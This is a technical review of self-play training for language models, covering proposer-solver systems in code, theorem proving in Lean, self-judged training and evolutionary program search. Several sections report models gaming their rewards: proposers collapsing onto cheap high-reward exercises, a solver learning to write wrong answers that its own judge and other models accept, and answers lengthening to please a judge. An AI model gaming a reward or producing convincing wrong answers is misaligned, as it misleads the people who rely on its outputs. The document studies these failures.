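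For each goalpost, the proposer first writes an easier version, called a lemma. It then writes a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the goalpost again. One goalpost is to count the squares a man in iron armor can reach on a grid where nearby magnets stop him from moving. Its lemma is to find the largest connected area of open squares in a grid, and the lift adds diagonal connections and more complex walls.

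If the solver succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the rewards are

lemma: [4p(1 − p)]⁵, for p from 0.3 to 0.7

lift: 10p[(1 − p)/0.9]⁹, for p from 0.1 to 0.5

and questions outside these ranges incur a penalty. The lemma reward peaks at a 50% success rate and the lift reward at 10%. Both are still difficulty rewards, and the proposer earns nothing extra if the solver makes progress on a goalpost.

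Across three runs, the solver solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once. The individual runs solved 6, 3 and 3, so only one goalpost was solved in more than one run. A goalpost solved at one point in training was often unsolved at the next, even with 100 attempts each time. This suggests that success rates were very low and that chance played a large part in which goalposts a run solved.

Jana and colleagues emphasize that the comparison models solved none of the 146 goalposts, but these problems were chosen partly because those models had failed on them. Some of the models might succeed if tested again, as Sundaram and colleagues' base model did. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows how much such selection can matter. Its researchers picked eight problems that one system had solved and two others had not, in 16 attempts each. The successful system's accuracy on them fell from 9.4%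 to 3.6% when they measured it with 256 attempts.

The results on new problems avoid this selection effect. GASP solved 33.7% of 216 later programming problems within 20 attempts, while the base model solved 29.7%, unguided self-play 31.2% and ordinary training on the real problems 33.1%. Guidance therefore seems to help self-play, though the unguided result comes from a single released model. GASP's lead over ordinary training is only about one problem. The researchers also chose each GASP checkpoint by its score on these same problems, so GASP's result may be somewhat high.

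The two-stage exercises may matter more for the hardest problems. When the proposer aimed directly for hard questions instead of writing a lemma first, three runs solved only two goalposts in total. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tested a related idea with better control over difficulty. It compared linked chains of easy, medium and hard questions with unrelated questions of matching difficulty. The linked chains led to better performance on medium and hard problems, so a question's relation to the target seems to matter as well as its difficulty.

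### Replications and larger models

*CompassPlay* includes an attempt to reproduce SOAR on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. During training, the model's coding accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% and its mathematics accuracy fell from 40.5% to 33.2%. This is weak evidence against the original result. No public code was available, so the researchers changed five parts of the procedure. They ran it only once, for 20 rounds, whereas the first promotion in the original run described above came only after about 27. They also measured general accuracy instead of performance on held-out hard problems.

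It did identify a practical weakness in SOAR's reward. Each round produced only two to four distinct reward values for 256 questions, so a useful question could receive the same score as a useless one in the same set. Jana and colleagues similarly object that measured progress can be rare or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

Other experiments support the idea that an easier question can make a hard problem solvable. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems that a model had failed in every sampled attempt and added one generated subproblem to each prompt. The model then solved 78 of them at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. Chance successes on a second test would not produce such a large increase. But the subproblems targeted skills identified from the original problems' solutions, so the result does not show that a model could find useful subproblems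 without those solutions. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) also found that generated stepping stones helped solvers of different abilities, and that models could be trained to write better ones.

Evidence from larger models is limited and less encouraging. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports gains for a 4-billion-parameter model that trained on problems it wrote itself. In related experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's successful software repairs solved an average of 23 out of 46 tasks, compared with 20 before training, a difference that chance could explain. A 27-billion-parameter model showed no improvement after two rounds of training on its own experience, but it had already solved about nine-tenths of the test problems, which left little room to detect any gain.

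## Long training runs in theorem proving

Only about a third of SOAR's most useful questions had correct reference answers. Formal proof avoids this problem, because a proposer that writes a theorem in Lean does not have to supply an answer. The theorem's statement determines what counts as a proof, so attempts at every new exercise can be checked exactly.

A mistranslated competition problem can still be a useful exercise. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, it remains a valid formal statement, which a solver can try to prove or disprove. But Lean cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving, which matters a great deal over a long run.

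### STP and barely provable theorems

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one language model to both propose theorems and prove them. The proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved, along with the proof and one lemma from it, and writes a related theorem. For example, given 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it wrote 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The solver attempts each new theorem 32 times, and the proposer then trains on the theorems that the solver proved in one to eight of those attempts.

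A further rule discards the fifth of the remaining theorems with the shortest proofs relative to their statements, since a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. Another gives more weight to theorems that resemble the unproved targets, so that the proposer keeps covering different topics. This weighting may not have been enough, because *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's theorems still tend to cluster on certain topics.

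The proposer's exercises give the solver many more successes to learn from than the unproved target statements do. In a run with Isabelle, another proof checker, 2.5 million attempts at the target statements produced only 131 correct proofs, while the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's theorems.

The main run used Lean and produced 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with a previous best of 13.2% from a different system. Dong and Ma also compared the original model with the final one on problems outside the training set:

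| Benchmark | Model | 128 attempts | 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (high-school level) | Base model | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| miniF2F (high-school level) | After STP | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| ProofNet (college level) | Base model | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| ProofNet (college level) | After STP | 19.5% | 23.9% |

In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models caught up with the trained models within tens or hundreds of attempts. The STP-trained model is still ahead at 3,200 attempts. Its lead there is slightly larger than at 128 attempts on miniF2F and slightly smaller on ProofNet. A version of the base model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 60.2% of miniF2F in 102,400 attempts, less than STP solved in 128. Some of STP's gain comes from practice on the benchmarks' validation problems, but a shorter run without them still reached 57.2% in 128 attempts and 61.1% in 3,200.

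Dong and Ma also examined 20 of the LeanWorkbook statements that STP had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because the original written problem omitted an assumption. They estimate that a perfect solver would prove between 39% and 69% of the collection. A training curve that levels off at 50% might therefore mean that the solver has proved nearly every provable statement.

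### AlphaProof's variants of one problem

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines a 3-billion-parameter network that suggests proof steps with a tree search like AlphaZero's. A version of the language model Gemini translated about a million written problems into about 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof first trained on these.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on a single target problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target until it proves the target. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, this method solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of training.

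Hubert and colleagues measured how the solve rate rises with computation, counted in days or hours on one of Google's AI chips:

| Method and computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam (undergraduate) problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

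These figures do not separate the benefit of the variants from that of extra computation, since 50 days is 100 times as long as 12 hours. Extending the search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 percentage points on the Olympiad problems, or about four points for every tenfold increase. If search alone had kept improving at that rate, it would have solved about 52% in 50 days and 56% in 500, not far below the results with variants. Such gains usually shrink as the remaining problems get harder, so the variants probably helped, but measuring how much would require running the search without them on the same budget.

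### Self-Guided Self-Play

In AlphaProof, the model that writes the variants does not learn from the results. The corresponding model in STP does, but it starts from theorems that the solver can already prove. Bailey and colleagues combined a trained proposer with exercises aimed at unsolved problems, and ran the system long enough to see whether progress would continue.

The Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) method has three roles: a solver, a proposer and a guide, which grades the proposer's exercises. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. The solver and proposer then train separately, while the guide stays fixed.

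The targets are 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, which other software had translated into Lean. The researchers removed theorems that two other provers could often solve, along with any whose negation one of those provers could prove. GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, then removed those it judged impossible. Each round of SGS has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
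2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new exercise, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The guide grades the exercises, and the proposer trains to earn a higher reward.

The proposer's reward is a difficulty term multiplied by the guide's score:

reward = D × G.

If the solver proves an exercise in a fraction s of its attempts, then D = 1 − s. However, D is zero if every attempt failed or if the exercise was among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide's score is

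G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, G is zero.

Suppose the solver proves an exercise in two of its eight attempts, so D is 0.75. If the guide scores it 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, G is 7 and the reward is 5.25. An equally difficult exercise with a very convoluted conclusion gets a reward of 0, however relevant it is. Because the reward is D times G, the proposer cannot make up for a useless exercise by making it harder.

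The main run generated over 6 billion tokens and went through the full set of targets more than 230 times.

### Separating speed from reach

To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets that each method had solved at least once:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the number of generations, meaning complete outputs from the model, and R₀ is the solve rate at the start. A is the asymptotic solve rate, the level the curve approaches with unlimited computation, so it measures reach on these problems. The other two parameters describe speed. C_mid is the number of generations at which the method has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises around that point.

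A faster method can have a lower ceiling. In a hypothetical example, two methods both start at R₀ = 0.40 and have B = 1. The faster one has C_mid = 0.5 million and a ceiling of A = 0.60, while the slower one has C_mid = 2 million and a ceiling of A = 0.67.

| Generations | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 53% | 49% |
| 8 million | 59% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 67% |

The curves cross at about 3.8 million generations, so researchers who stopped at 1 million would pick the method with the lower ceiling. Similarly, when Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their 3,323 theorems, SGS overtook STP only after about 1 million generations.

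### What SGS achieved

Bailey and colleagues mainly compared SGS with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They tried three versions of the latter, tuned the learning rate of each, and used the best as the baseline. This baseline trains the solver exactly as SGS does, so the two methods differ only in the exercises.

SGS's fitted asymptote is 67.1%, which the paper describes as 7% higher than the baseline's. The baseline's asymptote is therefore about 60% if the paper means percentage points, or about 63% if it means a relative increase. SGS passed the baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds and also outperformed repeated sampling from the original model.

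After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover does in four attempts at each. The solver had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target, so it was not necessarily the stronger prover, but the result does show how far training on a fixed set of problems can take a small model.

The baseline never solved 1,346 of the targets in 4 million generations. SGS solved almost 10% of these, or about 130, in 8 million.

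Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to proving one of them, the exercises for that target were more often suitable for training. We would expect this if the exercises were working as stepping stones, but it could also happen because the solver and proposer were improving generally. Comparing these targets with ones that stayed unsolved would help separate the two explanations.

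### How the proposer and solver collapse

Removing parts of SGS one at a time shows why earlier systems may have stopped improving. In one version, the proposer had no guide and never saw the unsolved targets. It generated many difficult theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but the system did no better than the baseline. Difficult theorems helped the solver with the targets only if they were related to those targets.

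*CompassPlay* provides some indirect support. It used the same theorems and the same 7-billion-parameter prover, but based its exercises on targets that the solver had already proved. Its novelty-weighted version proved 2,031 theorems, only slightly more than the 1,977 that Bailey and colleagues' baseline proved in about the same number of rounds. The two systems differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the choice of starting theorem.

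A second version showed the proposer the unsolved targets but left out the guide. It clearly beat the baseline, with an asymptote of 65.5%. But after about 4 million generations, the proposer began to write theorems with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C or D". Over 80% of its theorems came to have an "or" in the conclusion, compared with under 10% of the original targets, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these exercises than of those in full SGS, but they helped it less with the targets.

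In proposer collapse, the proposer finds a kind of exercise that earns a high reward and keeps producing it, even though it teaches the solver little. For example, a statement of the form "A or B" is true whenever either part is true, so the proposer can easily make a theorem more complicated without making it false by adding more parts. If the reward depends only on the solver's success rate, the proposer can earn as much for this kind of difficulty as for the kind that requires a new idea.

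In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) model all theorems as points in a network, with a link between two theorems if any solver would succeed on both at nearly the same rate. If the proposer moves at random along these links, and every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, then the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds, under some further assumptions about how well the solver learns. However, these theorems may be variations on one idea, such as longer and longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore suggest favoring exercises that bring more of the surrounding network within a few steps of what the solver can prove.

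The simplest way to prevent proposer collapse is to stop training the proposer, as AlphaProof does. When Bailey and colleagues tried this, it beat the baseline but did worse than training the proposer without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of exercise the fixed proposer could write. With few useful exercises left, training became little more than ordinary reinforcement learning.

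The solver can collapse as well. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its entropy fell quickly, meaning that it wrote nearly the same proof every time. The proposer earns nothing for an exercise that the solver proves in all eight attempts or in none. If a solver has a 50% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, all eight attempts will have the same result less than 1% of the time, but if it always writes the same proof, they always will. The proposer therefore lost its reward and stopped learning, and SGS ended up with essentially the same asymptote as CISPO alone.

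### How far the results support a wider reach

Bailey and colleagues chose the 1,346 hard theorems because the baseline had failed on them, so a second run of the baseline would probably solve some too. SGS also made more than 1,800 attempts at each theorem, while the baseline made about 1,200. A solver with a fixed success rate of one in 2,000 on a theorem has a 55% chance of failing all of the first 1,200 attempts, and then a 60% chance of at least one success in 1,800 new ones. Some of SGS's 130 or so successes could therefore have come from luck and extra attempts. Running the baseline again for 8 million generations, with the code and theorems that Bailey and colleagues have released, would show how many.

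The overall solve rate is better evidence, because it includes targets that the baseline solved but SGS may have missed. When SGS passed the baseline's asymptote, it had made at most 640 attempts at each target, about half as many as the baseline made in its whole run, so extra attempts cannot explain its lead. Both methods train the solver in the same way, so the exercises are the most likely cause.

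The solve rate is cumulative, so a theorem counts as solved even if the solver proved it only once, by luck. The share of targets that the solver could prove within eight attempts also rose steadily during training, so luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the solver was practicing on these same theorems, so STP's results on separate benchmarks are better evidence that self-play can help with new problems.

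The 67.1% asymptote is also a prediction. The baseline solved 1,977 targets and SGS solved fewer than 135 of the others, so SGS solved at most about 63.6% of the full set by the end of its run. At least 3.5 points of the asymptote, or more than 110 theorems, come from extending the fitted curve past that point. The fit is fairly stable, since removing the last 30% of the data lowered the asymptote by only 1.6%. But if the proposer collapsed in a new way later, a curve fitted to the earlier rounds would not predict it. Some false theorems may also have survived the filters, and these could lower the asymptote because they can't be proved.

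The guide's effect is less certain than that of the exercises as a whole. The guide raised the asymptote by 1.6 points, but refitting the main curve to random halves of its data changed the estimated asymptote by about 1.1 points. These refits do not capture variation between training runs, and the paper compares only one run of each version. The version with the guide did have a higher solve rate throughout training, and its advantage might grow in longer runs, because the proposer without the guide collapsed only about halfway through.

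People also contributed more to the guide than the name "self-guided" suggests. After a long test run, Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's theorems and changed the guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found. The final instructions give the worst complexity grade to conclusions that join many unrelated statements with "or", the fault that appeared when the researchers removed the guide. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed language model can apply a rule against a known kind of collapse, but not that it would detect an unfamiliar one. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a guide that learns during training which exercises help.

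## Self-play without human problems or outside answers

Self-Guided Self-Play needed a list of target theorems and a proof checker. In other systems, a language model writes all of its own problems, and in some it also decides which answers are right. *LongZero* (2026) describes how this approach spread from code and mathematics to games and agents. Developers often call the approach learning from "zero data", although the base model was already trained on a vast amount of human text.

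### How four systems decide what is correct

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept an exact outside check by running programs in Python. One model proposes and solves three kinds of task. In a deduction task, the solver might get a program that doubles a number and adds one, along with the input 4, and have to predict the output, 9. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find the input. In an induction task, it gets pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python first runs each proposed program to reject any that crash or behave unpredictably, and later checks the solver's answers. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns the most for tasks that the solver gets right only occasionally.

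R-Zero (2025) works on mathematics and has no program to run. The solver answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference, or pseudo-label. The solver earns a reward for matching that label. A separate model, the proposer, earns a reward for problems that leave the solver uncertain and a penalty for repeating the wording of other problems in the same batch (Mishra, 2026, *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*).

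*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on majority votes but uses one model as both proposer and solver. It starts from a single problem, "What is 1+1?", and adds each valid new problem to a pool that it draws on when writing later ones. The proposer's reward is highest when 70% of the solver's answers agree and drops to zero when agreement is below 50% or above 90%. The reward is also higher for problems that need longer solutions and for problems whose meaning is far from anything in the pool.

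SCOPE covers tasks with no single right answer, such as summaries and plans. In this system, by Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, the proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task about it. A frozen copy of the base model, the judge, turns the article into a list of criteria. The solver never receives the article and has to search for what it needs. Its score, g, is the share of criteria that the judge considers met. The solver's reward is mainly g, with a deduction for very long answers, and the proposer's main reward is

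1 − 2|ḡ − 0.5|,

where ḡ is the average score over several attempts. A task with an average of 0.5 earns 1, and a task with an average of 0.8 earns 0.4. SCOPE therefore takes in outside text, but no outside verdict on the solver's answers.

### Gains in average score

OpenSIR and SCOPE both improved models that had already undergone extensive post-training. The table compares the two methods with ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of human-selected problems.

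| System and model | Test | Before | After self-play | After training on human-selected problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSIR, Llama-3.2-3B | Seven mathematics benchmarks | 25.6 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| OpenSIR, Qwen3-8B | Same | 73.8 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | Eight open-ended benchmarks | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | Same | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | Same | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

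The SCOPE models trained for three rounds. Some of their improvement came from learning to use the search tool, which they picked up only during the first round. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.5 of its 10.4 points in that round. A model other than SCOPE's own judge graded the final tests, so the gains are not just higher marks from that judge. The models also improved by 8 to 14 points on factual questions with known answers, where persuasive writing does less to raise the score.

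Kwan and colleagues ran Absolute Zero and R-Zero on the four models they used for OpenSIR. Average mathematics scores rose by at most 1.6 points, and on Qwen3-8B they fell by 2.0 points with Absolute Zero and 2.7 with R-Zero. The original papers reported much larger gains, but their experiments started from base models, which have more room to improve. Kwan and colleagues may also have tuned OpenSIR, their own method, more carefully than the other two.

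All of these are average scores. A study of logic puzzles also measured reach.

### Knights and Knaves

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used Knights and Knaves puzzles to measure what a model loses when it judges its own work. Every character in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding characters makes it harder. Humans supplied the puzzles, so only the source of the verdicts varied.

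The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each solution 16 times. In the main setting, a solution counts as good if at least 60% of the judgments approve it and as bad if at least 60% reject it. Training then makes good solutions more likely relative to bad ones. The comparison runs used the true answers instead. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google:

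| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own judgments, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own judgments, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own judgments, small puzzles then medium | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True answers, small puzzles then medium | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

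The model trained only on puzzles with two or three people, except where the table lists medium puzzles. Training on its own judgments still nearly doubled its success on puzzles with six to eight people, so what it learned carried over to harder cases. But a single round with true answers beat every version that relied on the model's own judgments. The usual comparison, 44.8% with its own judgments against 53.3% with true answers, is between two-stage runs. After one round, the gap is smaller (40.7% against 46.6%).

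In another version, the model criticizes and revises its solutions before training. One round of this raised the 4B model to 42.2%. The 12B model went from 47.5% to 52.8%. It reached 53.6% with true answers, but the 0.8-point difference is within the variation between test runs. On the largest puzzles, it scored 27.5% with its own judgments and 27.0% with true answers.

Training improved the 4B model's success rate on single attempts much more than the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. After three rounds, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. When the same model trained on its own judgments of general reasoning problems, pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the training mostly sharpened what the model could already do.

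Lucky guesses make pass@32 an imprecise measure here, though. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, and 32 random guesses at each puzzle would solve about 60% of the whole test. Scores had room to rise above 78%, so a real improvement on the largest puzzles could still have shown up, but small changes would be hard to see. The comparison also leaves out the models trained on true answers, so it doesn't test whether outside answers would have widened the range of puzzles a model could solve.

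### Wrong labels and repeated problems

Training a model on its own judgments works only if they are better than chance. Qi and colleagues gave the 4B model 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions to judge. At first it accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect ones, a very weak signal. After one round of training it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect ones, so the solver and the verifier improved together. The 1B model started at 16 correct and 15 incorrect, no better than guessing, and training on its own judgments barely raised its puzzle score, as expected from its tiny generation-verification gap.

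Majority voting has a related problem. The proposer looks for questions that are hard for the solver, but the solver's answers disagree most on those questions, so the most common answer is less likely to be right. Kwan and colleagues measured this by changing the minimum agreement at which OpenSIR's proposer could earn its difficulty reward. They then checked 300 problems from each version against the majority answer of GPT-5, a much stronger model.

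| Lowest agreement rewarded | Labels matching GPT-5 | Solver's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29.6 |
| 30% | 52% | 27.8 |
| 10% | 42% | 26.0 |

With the lowest threshold, more than half the labels differed from GPT-5's answers, and the solver ended up only 0.4 points above its starting score. OpenSIR avoids this by keeping to problems on which most of the solver's answers agree. That makes training more stable, but it also excludes problems the solver almost never solves, which matter most for extending what it can solve. Training with a proof checker can include those problems, because the checker can verify a correct proof even if it appears only once in a thousand attempts.

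The problems can also become repetitive. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, cite a report that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write programs that return their input unchanged. They also cite reports that R-Zero's performance peaks early and then declines. Mishra calls the narrowing of problems curriculum collapse and argues that R-Zero's penalty for repeated wording can't prevent it. The penalty misses the same idea in different words, and it applies only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat the same type of problem in the next one. An exact verifier does not solve this, since Bailey and colleagues' proposer also collapsed even though Lean checked every proof.

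### A judge that accepts more wrong answers

A model judge can fail even when the problems are sound. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics using only its own verdicts as the reward. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them, without seeing the correct answer at either step. Training then made the accepted answers more likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

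After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The solver had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. When Zhou showed the original judge wrong answers from before and after the first round of training, it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the rise came from changes in the answers. The wrong answers also fooled other models. Even a panel that required unanimous approval from models of three families accepted at least 55% of them.

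The starting accuracy was low because Zhou made the solver answer in a short format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. Low accuracy leaves room for a large gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the solver's true accuracy a, since that gap can be at most 1 − a. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. The failure is therefore small on problems the solver usually gets right, but it could be severe on those it usually gets wrong, where self-play would have to succeed to produce new abilities.

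Zhou found that the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the solver could in its restricted format. A judge that is no better than the solver lacks this advantage, and in a programming test the same rule made the smallest judge slightly worse. Using an independent solution as the training reward prevented the inflation, but accuracy stayed about the same. Even rewarding answers that were actually correct raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the judge was not the only obstacle.

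The danger remains even when the judge is frozen. SCOPE's judge never changes, but it tends to give longer answers higher marks. When Kwan and colleagues removed the length penalty, Qwen3-8B's answers grew longer until training broke down, and its score fell to 32.8, below the original 37.7. Without a check that tasks concern their source article, the proposer drifted toward generic tasks and the score fell to 37.4. Both versions had looked normal for two rounds. As with the guide in Self-Guided Self-Play, people had to identify a weakness and write a rule against it. Some evolutionary systems instead replace their evaluators during the search.

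### Whether there is anything left to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause: the system keeps producing data, but the data no longer contains anything the solver can learn. They define learnable information by asking for the shortest description of a dataset. Suppose P is a predictor that fits within a fixed size and computing budget. The best P minimizes

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

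where |P| is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. For the best predictor, the first term measures learnable information, meaning patterns worth storing. The second measures what still looks random.

A million copies of one easy exercise score low on both terms, while a million random digits score almost zero on the first and high on the second. Useful exercises need a high score on the first term, which depends on the solver as well as the data. A difficult proof may be full of structure but look like noise to a solver that can't follow it. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason many systems target problems that the solver gets right about half the time.

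To estimate learnable information, they train a model on the data and record how surprised it is by each token, Zᵢ, before learning from it. They then subtract the fully trained model's surprise at the same token:

Σᵢ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(Zᵢ))].

Here Pᵢ is the model just before it sees token i, and P_M is the model at the end. If a token's probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, its surprise falls from 3 bits to 1, so the token contributes 2 bits. A random digit is as surprising at the end as at the start, so it contributes nothing.

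Liu and colleagues applied this measure to coding self-play modeled on Absolute Zero. Tasks that required writing a program contained much more learnable information than tasks of predicting an input or output. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of growing steadily. This fits their explanation, but the experiments were small and do not show that the fluctuations caused the solver to stop improving. They also point out that a dataset can contain plenty of structure that is useless for the task. The measure therefore can't replace tests of what the solver can do.

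### Attempts to keep self-play going

The best-tested remedy is to reward variety. Without its diversity reward, OpenSIR covered 3,328 mathematical concepts instead of 5,914, and the Llama-3.2-3B solver scored 26.8 instead of 29.6. Mishra's system, Prism, remembers variety from one round to the next. It divides mathematics into 128 regions, based on the meaning of about 12,500 existing problems, and counts how often the proposer visits each one. The reward for a problem is

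D × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄)),

where D is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, n is the recent count for the problem's region and n̄ is the average count. At the ideal difficulty, a problem from an unvisited region earns 6, and one from a region with an average count earns about 2.8. A problem that is far too hard earns nothing, however unusual it is.

Prism scored about 4 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, a set of American competition problems, and had the best single-attempt accuracy on six of seven benchmarks among the systems tested. It also restarts the proposer from the latest solver in each round, so variety may not account for all of the gain. Its map of mathematics comes from human problems, so it still uses some human data.

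Training the proposer along with the solver also helps. With a fixed proposer, OpenSIR's solver scored 25.9, barely above the 25.6 it started with. In SCOPE, freezing the proposer after the first round reduced the later gain from 3.4 points to 0.8, because the tasks became too easy.

Liu and colleagues also recommend bringing in new outside material that suits the solver's current level and giving the model more capacity as it improves, through either more parameters or more time to reason. They tested neither recommendation in a full self-play run. SCOPE partly tests the first, since its proposer draws on Wikipedia. When Kwan and colleagues extended the Qwen3-8B run to six rounds, the score rose by 5.4 points in the first three and by 1.7 in the next three. Fresh documents kept the model improving for longer than many earlier systems, but the gains still shrank. Liu and colleagues also found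 that larger solvers at first extracted more learnable information from the same kind of data and then less, which they attribute to memorization. Making the model bigger may therefore not be enough.

### What the outside check is worth

Qi and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much improvement is lost when models train without true answers. The table shows, for each model, the best result from one round of self-judged training and how much of the gain from training with true answers it recovered.

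| Model | Before | Own judgments | True answers | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

The two models that recovered most were also the best at the puzzles to begin with. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the 7B Qwen model recovered much less than the 4B Gemma model. Removing the outside check therefore seems to do little harm when a model is already fairly good at a task, but a lot when it usually fails. Four models on one kind of puzzle are limited evidence, but Zhou's bound also suggests this.

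The check also seems to matter more late in training than early. When the 4B model trained with its own judgments on small puzzles and then with true answers on medium ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers throughout. In the opposite order, training with its own judgments added at most 1.4 points to the score it had reached with true answers. A developer with few reliable answers might therefore do best to save them until the model's own judgments stop helping.

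## Evolutionary search over programs

In evolutionary search over programs, a language model edits code and an automatic scorer runs every new version. The scorer is an outside check, like the true answers in the puzzle experiments. But most of these systems never train the model, so anything learned during the search has to be stored outside the model's weights.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

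FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), it needed millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. It typically needs only thousands of samples and works better with stronger models.

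To use AlphaEvolve, a person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change and supplies a scoring function. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model, in this case Gemini 2.0 Flash or Pro, proposes edits to the parent.
3. The scorer runs the edited program, starting with small tests so that it can drop bad candidates early.
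4. The program and its score go into the database, which favors high scorers but also keeps programs that work differently, because a new approach may score badly at first.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the answer, rather than evolving the answer directly. Each program starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tend to make large gains from a crude start, while later ones specialize in small refinements.

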